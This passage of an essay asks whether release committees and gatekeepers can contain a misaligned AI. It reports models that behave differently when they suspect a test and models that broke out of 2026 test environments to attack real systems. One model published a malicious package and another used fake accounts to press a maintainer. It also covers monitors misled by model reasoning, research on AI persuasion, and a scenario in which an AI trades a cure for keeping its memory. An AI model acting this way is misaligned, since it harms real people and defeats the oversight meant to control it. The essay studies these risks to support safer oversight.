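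Testers are also short of time and money, because new models come out quickly and the cost of computing is soaring (Axios, 2026, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous level. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, the advisory group and the board committee can be only as well informed as the people who do this work.

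### Models that suspect a test

The obvious way for a misaligned model to deceive a release committee is to behave well whenever it thinks it is being tested. Christiano told an audience in Toronto that AI systems can become aware of a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants. They may therefore behave differently after testing.

Current models very often suspect that they are being tested. When UK AISI examined an early version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

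A model's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm if the model acts the same way regardless. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude asks for this, and allows the model to mention that it thinks it is in a test. But Anthropic's audit suggests that the suspicion sometimes affects what the model does. The company looked inside its models for signs that they were treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. The suspicion could have made a choice safer, more reckless, or different in a way that has no bearing on safety.

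Suppose a committee is deciding whether to release a new model, and that one new model in ten is misaligned. Suppose also that well-aligned models pass the tests 95% of the time. If misaligned models pass only 20% of the time, a pass cuts the chance that this model is misaligned from 10% to about 2%. If misaligned models recognise the tests and also pass 95% of the time, the chance stays at 10%. The committee then learns nothing from a pass, and adding members who read the same results wouldn't help.

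Tests can also miss problems when the model hides nothing. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Bilge (2026) argues that testing can show that a behaviour exists but not that it is absent. That is true of safety tests in general, and engineers still learn a lot from testing bridges and aircraft. But an AI model, unlike a bridge, may behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

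Developers have also begun to use models to build the tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the systems that evaluated them. There is no sign that either model sabotaged anything. Still, a release committee would want evidence that the model had no part in producing, and this practice makes such evidence harder to get.

### Models that left their test environments in 2026

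Several models acted outside their test environments in 2026, before any committee had decided to allow it. In the most serious case at OpenAI, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, the company's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that a research model OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation had also exchanged messages with one another. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The technical barriers failed, and there is no report that the models persuaded an employee to help.

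Bilge uses this case to argue against testing first and releasing later. Testing an AI agent requires running it, and a capable enough agent may do damage during the test. If it did, the release committee could no longer contain the model by refusing to release it.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, three in July and another in September. In its September assessment of them, Anthropic describes cybersecurity exercises in which it told Claude models they had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

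The models reached the internet because of the misconfiguration. Anthropic attributes what they did there to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

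A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which can make the test misleading. If it has the same suspicion during real use, it may treat the people it deals with as if they weren't real.

Nobody had to be persuaded for any of these four incidents to happen. They were still releases by the definition used here, because someone set up a test environment without realising that it gave a model influence outside the box. One partner organisation had built all four exercises. The incidents followed the any-one rule, which a company never chooses. Under that rule, a single person's mistake is enough for a release, no matter how many executives must sign off on the finished model.

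After the Mythos 5 incident, an AI monitor and Anthropic's own investigators both took the models' statements too much at face value. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the record of the incident, the model's written reasoning convinced it that the environment was a simulation and no real harm was taking place. Other monitors would have caught it. The investigators were skilled people reading a transcript after the event, under pressure to publish. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it shouldn't have been so confident, because its only evidence was the models' own word. Nobody has shown that the model was lying.

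In a separate incident, a model did try to win over a person. In July, UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst of them, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer was a gatekeeper for that project, and the fake accounts played the same part as the fake colleagues on the Arup call. UK AISI calls this an attempt and says it caused no real-world harm, so it seems to have failed.

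In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the case in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the newer models, or they may have noticed that they were being tested. A release committee would face the same question about any new model that scored better than the last.

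The next breach came on 20 September, when an OpenAI research model on a training task gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the breach within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI blamed a flaw in its network configuration, and again nothing suggests that the model persuaded anyone. The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

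The alarm worked fairly well, but two and a half hours is a slow response, since an AI can do a great deal in that time. The 35-second stop should help, though a person or a program still has to decide to use it.

### Staff who sympathise and staff who object

Christiano also expects an AI that wanted to undermine human control to look for help. He said it could "recruit human allies" or play people with conflicting goals against one another, and could leave the public unsure whether the AI, a company or the government was to blame. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the means to slow down later. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one person close to the company's oversight would prefer it not to train bigger models for now.

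*Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will eventually hand decision-making to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, is very different from one that governs society. Axios stood by its report.

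An employee who holds the view Axios describes could still be a strict gatekeeper. Someone can think a trustworthy superintelligence should one day make decisions without wanting to release an untested one this year, and might be especially anxious to get alignment right first. As with the petitions, though, an AI may find it easiest to persuade people who already half agree with it. Nobody has published figures on how many employees hold this view or whether any of them can approve a release, so how much it adds to the risk is unknown.

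A committee also needs to hear from employees who think something is wrong. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

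Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company that guards dangerous technology needs rules about information, and it must be able to enforce them against safety researchers too. But other employees will react to what they believe happened. If they conclude that raising a concern in the wrong way could get them fired, some will keep quiet, and a large staff provides much less safety when few people report what they see.

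OpenAI does have formal channels. Any employee can nominate an incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish it. The embedded assessors, including METR, arrived about five weeks after the firings, under protocols that provide for discussions with staff. Those discussions could give a worried employee an approved way to talk to an outsider, which the dispute with Korbak was partly about. The assessors could ask staff in confidence whether they will use these discussions that way, and publish what they find.

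## Whether the evidence extends to a superintelligence

None of the models that left their test environments in 2026 was a superintelligence, and people who study AI persuasion disagree about how much more persuasive one would be. In *Persuasion Undermining Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked selected researchers about scenarios in which an AI talks people into weakening its containment or oversight. The researchers disagreed widely about which scenarios were riskiest because they had different views of how effective AI persuasion is.

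### How good a persuader the AI would need to be

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean anything from a slight edge over the best salesperson to mind control. Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, sorts human ability into rough tiers: the median person, the median professional at their own job (such as a diplomat in a negotiation), and the best humans (such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy or Bill Clinton talking politics in person). On this scale, an AI would count as superhuman if it were meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways.

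Linch's October 2026 estimate, which placed AI between an average person and an average professional, covered every kind of persuasion. In December, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) kept that estimate only for the wider world, where persuasion includes maintaining relationships and building movements. For laboratory conversations, it placed current models between professionals and the best humans. One reason for the lower estimate is that businesses that depend on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other white-collar employers, whereas software engineers adopted it very quickly once it could do much of their work. This evidence is indirect, since a sales firm might hold back simply because customers hang up on machines.

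Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to pass the best humans in the near future. Recent signs that AI is speeding up AI research have made Linch somewhat less confident that this will happen before that research is fully automated. Linch has in mind an AI that is substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics. The prediction doesn't depend on "cognitive exploits", inputs that would hijack a person's thinking. An AI that good at politics could still fail to persuade a particular person. Clinton spent two weeks at Camp David in 2000 with the Israeli and Palestinian leaders without getting an agreement.

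Binder argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026) that an AI could be extremely persuasive without manipulating anyone. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is good for them and show them the evidence. An AI that knew what many people wanted could find far more of these actions than a human could, including trades between people who would never have thought of dealing with each other. Honest persuasion therefore sets a minimum for how persuasive the AI could be, which Binder expects to be well above human level.

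Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. The Senate had handed out its 203 committee seats largely by seniority, so many senators sat on committees they didn't much want. Johnson talked them into exchanges that left them better off and owing him favours. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but dealt with him anyway. If Binder is right, a gatekeeper's distrust of the AI would be a weaker defence than it sounds, because she could distrust it completely and still see that its offer was good.

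Johnson could make so many trades because the seats were so badly allocated, and a boxed AI might find fewer trades to make. A project can forbid staff to accept personal favours, but it can't easily stop them from caring about sick people or the success of their own research, and the AI could offer to help with either.

*Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that even less persuasive ability would be enough. The post grew out of an argument with a friend who thought society would resist a power-seeking AI because people, unlike computers, notice when something strange is happening and push back. The post's answer is that Lenin and Bonaparte also met resistance but still took power, and an AI could do whatever they did. An AI could also back several human allies at once and, like Lenin, wait years for a crisis. According to the post, it would probably target the heads of AI companies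 first, because they already believe AI will turn out well and are fond of what they have built.

The historical examples are all people who succeeded, and most people with Lenin's ambitions failed. This weakens the argument unless the AI can keep trying after many failures, and a boxed AI may not get that many attempts, since it could be reported and shut down after one refused request. The point about company heads is more worrying, because OpenAI's leadership can approve a release unless the board committee steps in.

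All three arguments could be right even if there are people no AI could win over. Yudkowsky's strong claim, that a sufficiently intelligent AI could take over anyone's mind through text, goes much further. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* explicitly rejects the idea that AIs would have that sort of power. It predicts that AIs will get most people to do things that are "slightly crazy", such as turning against a loyal adviser, but says they probably couldn't convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

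Nobody has found an input that makes people do whatever its designer wants. The closest known case may be the flashing lights in a 1997 episode of the cartoon *Pokémon*, which sent more than 600 Japanese children to hospital, many of them with seizures. This shows that a pattern on a screen can disrupt a brain, but not that it can make someone take a specific action, such as signing a form. A text-only channel also rules out flashing lights.

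### Why sceptics expect people to hold out

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has made perhaps the fullest case that people are hard to fool. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he reasons that our ancestors would have evolved to stop listening to others if believing them had usually done harm. People must therefore have ways to sort good information from bad, which Mercier calls open vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already believe, consider the arguments for it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. When these checks fail, he argues, people more often reject something true than accept something false.

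Studies of mass persuasion mostly support him. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact has no effect on whom people vote for in general elections. People can resist persuasion even in captivity. During the Korean War, Chinese captors tried to convert American prisoners while controlling their food, mail and company. When the war ended, 21 of several thousand refused to go home, and some of those feared prosecution for informing on other prisoners.

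Mercier also thinks that people often hold strange beliefs without acting on them. Many Americans told pollsters they believed a conspiracy theory about a child-abuse ring connected to a Washington pizzeria. Some left the restaurant bad reviews, and one man went there with a rifle. These numbers are reassuring if a committee must agree unanimously to release the AI, but if any one member can release it, 21 converts or even one person willing to act would be enough.

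Costello and colleagues accept that people are not gullible and that strong arguments move them more than weak ones. Yet in their experiments, an AI allowed to lie promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. Vigilance depends on being able to check claims. If an AI invents a convincing document about a subject the listener doesn't know, the listener may be misled because they sensibly respond to strong evidence. Vigilance also evolved among people, for whom a long record of being right was hard to fake. A misaligned AI wouldn't have to fake its record, since it could be right for years before it told an important lie.

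The strongest recent statement of the sceptical view is *Where is all the AI persuasion?* by the blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026). Tadepalli reasons that if AI can out-argue champion debaters, campaigns and intelligence agencies should already be getting visible results from it. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending but lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models covered five operations, none of which had reached much of a real audience. Many such operations replied to their own posts because nobody else did.

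Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have agreed to pay attention, and people who sign up probably don't hold their opinions very firmly. Outside the laboratory, a persuader first has to get people to listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that getting attention is hard, and adds that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. UK AISI is unsure whether people outside an experiment would choose to have the long, detailed conversations in which AI persuades best.

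The election results are weak evidence by themselves. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, polls miss for many reasons, and an advertisement is very different from a conversation. Other cases suggest that AI deception can work on an organisation rather than the public. UK AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions reports of state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. People ran those schemes, but a project that hired such a worker would have an insider who was disloyal from the start.

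More importantly, getting people's attention is hardly a problem with gatekeepers, because their job is to read what the AI writes. One campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot got replies from only 1.7% of them, and between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would lead to about 170 to 340 long conversations, which is too few to win an election but plenty for an AI that needs only one accomplice. Tadepalli's point about weakly held opinions is more relevant, because a gatekeeper who has thought about the dangers for years is likely to be harder to persuade than a volunteer with a mild view on a policy proposal.

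Linch largely agrees with Tadepalli about the present, and gives real-world effects more weight than experiments. They differ on what this means for the future. Tadepalli thinks it suggests that progress on tasks with a clear score may not carry over to messier ones. Linch thinks the best humans show how much room today's models have to improve, and sees no reason for AI to stop at the level of those humans.

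Some sceptics think there is a limit to how much extra intelligence can improve persuasion. Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling, because two careful players always draw however intelligent they are, while chess has a very high one. Persuasion might be closer to noughts and crosses, since the listener can resist, moods and events interfere, and nobody knows which argument would have worked. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes this prediction and a similar one about forecasting.

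The experiments don't settle whether a superintelligence could persuade its gatekeepers to release it. AI has already beaten professional canvassers at getting donations, but people were giving away only part of a £1 bonus, which is hardly acting against their own interests. Even if there is a low limit on how persuasive a speech to the public can be, the limit may be higher for a conversation, which can address one person's particular hopes and inconsistencies instead of having to suit everybody. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that an AI with a good enough model of someone could practise without arousing suspicion, by testing arguments on the model and showing the person only the best one. Another commenter doubts that it is so simple, since people respond to who is speaking and to social pressure as well as to the words.

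A gatekeeper can also refuse even if she can't answer the argument. Scott Alexander calls a similar habit "epistemic learned helplessness" and thinks it is sensible for people who know that a clever enough speaker could make almost anything sound right. Refusing works well against a request to open the box, but not for someone in Alice's job.

### Whether the present advantage would grow

The AI's lead over coached debaters seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote, since the lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length. This advantage can't grow much further. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so the AI's six messages of roughly 294 words each would take more than seven minutes to read. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so even if people had done nothing but read, the AI could have told them only about twice as much.

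A superintelligence would therefore have to persuade better by choosing better words, and there is little evidence so far that greater general ability leads to better word choice. According to Simon, an earlier study of 19 models found that larger ones were more persuasive, but that extra training in persuasion and instructions to include many facts mattered more. UK AISI likewise expects future gains to come more from such training than from size. If that is right, a company could keep its models less persuasive by not training them to persuade. But it would have to watch for accidental training, since a model rewarded for pleasing people may also learn to persuade them.

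Limiting how much an AI can say keeps it from gaining an advantage by saying more than a human, but a superintelligence might still choose its words better. A chess program gets as many moves as its human opponent and wins because its moves are better. Whether a superintelligence limited to 50 words would have a similar advantage depends on how persuasive 50 words can be, so the tie with the debaters is evidence only about current models.

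Telling a gatekeeper that she is dealing with an AI may make her easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person, though a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing because they assumed that a chatbot's position was fixed. A warning that the AI may be dangerous would presumably have a different effect. A project could also require its gatekeepers to write down an objection to everything the AI proposes.

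A gatekeeper may find it hard to notice an AI's influence on her. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 86% of participants in an Anthropic study followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a part in their decision. Following advice can be reasonable, but a guard who doesn't notice the influence can't correct for it, and would honestly tell her managers that the decision was her own.

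Cross-examining the AI has its own risks. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a study of 72 management consultants who tried to check the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4 by questioning it. The model defended its answers more intensely the harder they pushed. Walsh advises checking the AI's work outside the conversation and using separate AIs as judges.

Those judges can be swayed too. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had one AI seek approval from another for something the second should have rejected under a policy it had been given, such as computer code with a known security flaw. When the researchers told the first AI to deceive the reviewer, approvals rose by 31 percentage points. Instructions to persuade without lying raised them by 19 points, and instructions to use threats by 6. Part of the increase came from the experiment's rules,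 which let an AI with these instructions keep trying after a rejection but ended the comparison runs at the reviewer's first decision. A project could therefore make rejections final and let the reviewer see the evidence without talking to the AI that wants approval.

Even an honest reviewer helps only if the gatekeeper knows what to do when two AIs disagree. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* lists several ways people might respond: trusting one AI for no good reason, dismissing the dispute as an ordinary mistake, or no longer trusting either. A gatekeeper has an easier choice than a politician, because she can treat any disagreement as a reason not to release the AI. Binder considers a "guardian-angel" AI that would compare offers and bargain on a person's behalf, but worries that a smarter AI would use each small advantage to gain another. If the guardian is always the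 weaker of the two, its advice may be least reliable on the most important offers.

The effect of a long relationship is perhaps the hardest to predict from experiments that last a few minutes. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives an evolutionary argument similar to Mercier's but narrower: we shouldn't expect people to change their behaviour in important ways after short contacts with someone they don't trust. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, and an AI could spend as much time with a person as they do. Over months, the contact would no longer be short, and the person's distrust would weaken.

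A long relationship also gives people more chances to catch the AI in a lie, unless it lies very rarely. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* compares AIs that advise politicians with human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field. Politicians don't do everything these advisers say, and democracies have survived their influence. The post's author replies that those politicians still did most of the important thinking themselves. Both expect the greatest danger when people can no longer follow the issues and have to defer to AI, though the commenter wouldn't call that persuasion.

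### A cure in return for a small concession

Suppose Maria is a trained gatekeeper, and the AI she guards has designed a drug for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. A hospital with no contact with the AI has tested the drug, and it works. But it is so expensive to make that few patients can get it. The AI offers a cheap way to make it and asks in return to keep its notes, because the project erases the AI's memory every night. The project's manual treats memory as a setting, so Maria can agree without asking anyone.

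Binder's argument suggests that the gatekeeper will be strongly tempted, and that the AI won't need to lie, because the benefit is real. The harm, if there is any, comes from the AI becoming slightly more powerful, and is shared by everyone on Earth. If rival projects are getting similar offers, patients would die because she refused, and her refusal would do almost nothing to keep AI in general from gaining power.

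She could try to compare the lives that accepting would save with the expected loss of life. Suppose people would need five years to find a cheap method without the AI's help, so accepting saves 500,000 lives. If the notes add a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people, the expected loss is 800,000 lives and she should refuse. If the added chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 80,000 and she should accept. She can't learn which figure is right from the hospital's trial, because it verified only the drug and nobody has verified the request. The AI probably knows more than anyone else about what it would do with the notes, but it has an interest in what she concludes.

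A follower of Mercier would expect Maria to notice this. People are most vigilant when a speaker has something to gain, and the obvious question is why the AI wants its notes. Even an impressive cure is no answer to that question. She also doesn't have to win an argument about probabilities, because she can simply say that the project never trades with the AI, much as some governments refuse to pay ransoms. For the sceptics, the outcome depends on whether she had that rule before the offer came and whether her managers would support her once patients' families heard about it.

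Linch's idea of persuasion includes changing what people think others believe or will do. The AI might tell Maria, perhaps truthfully, that the night-shift gatekeeper is ready to agree, so refusing would only delay the cure by a few hours. Maria's decision would matter even less under the argument in *Slightly super persuasion will do*, because if she refuses, the AI can make the same offer to the night shift, and it needs only one of them to accept. On Yudkowsky's strong claim, the AI could have persuaded her without offering a cure.

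Suppose Maria agrees. Next month the AI offers a treatment for another disease and asks for longer messages, and later it offers another and asks for a medical database. Each request might pass the same calculation, because each comes with a new treatment. But if Maria judges each request on its own, she will overlook that the concessions could be much more dangerous together. With notes, the AI can remember what moved her last week, and with longer messages it can make more use of what it remembers.

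The project could change the manual so that memory counts as a release and needs the whole committee's consent. The cure would tempt all the members for the same reason, so if one gave in, the others might well do the same. But they would at least see the requests together, and the AI would have to justify each new concession to people who had a list of the earlier ones.
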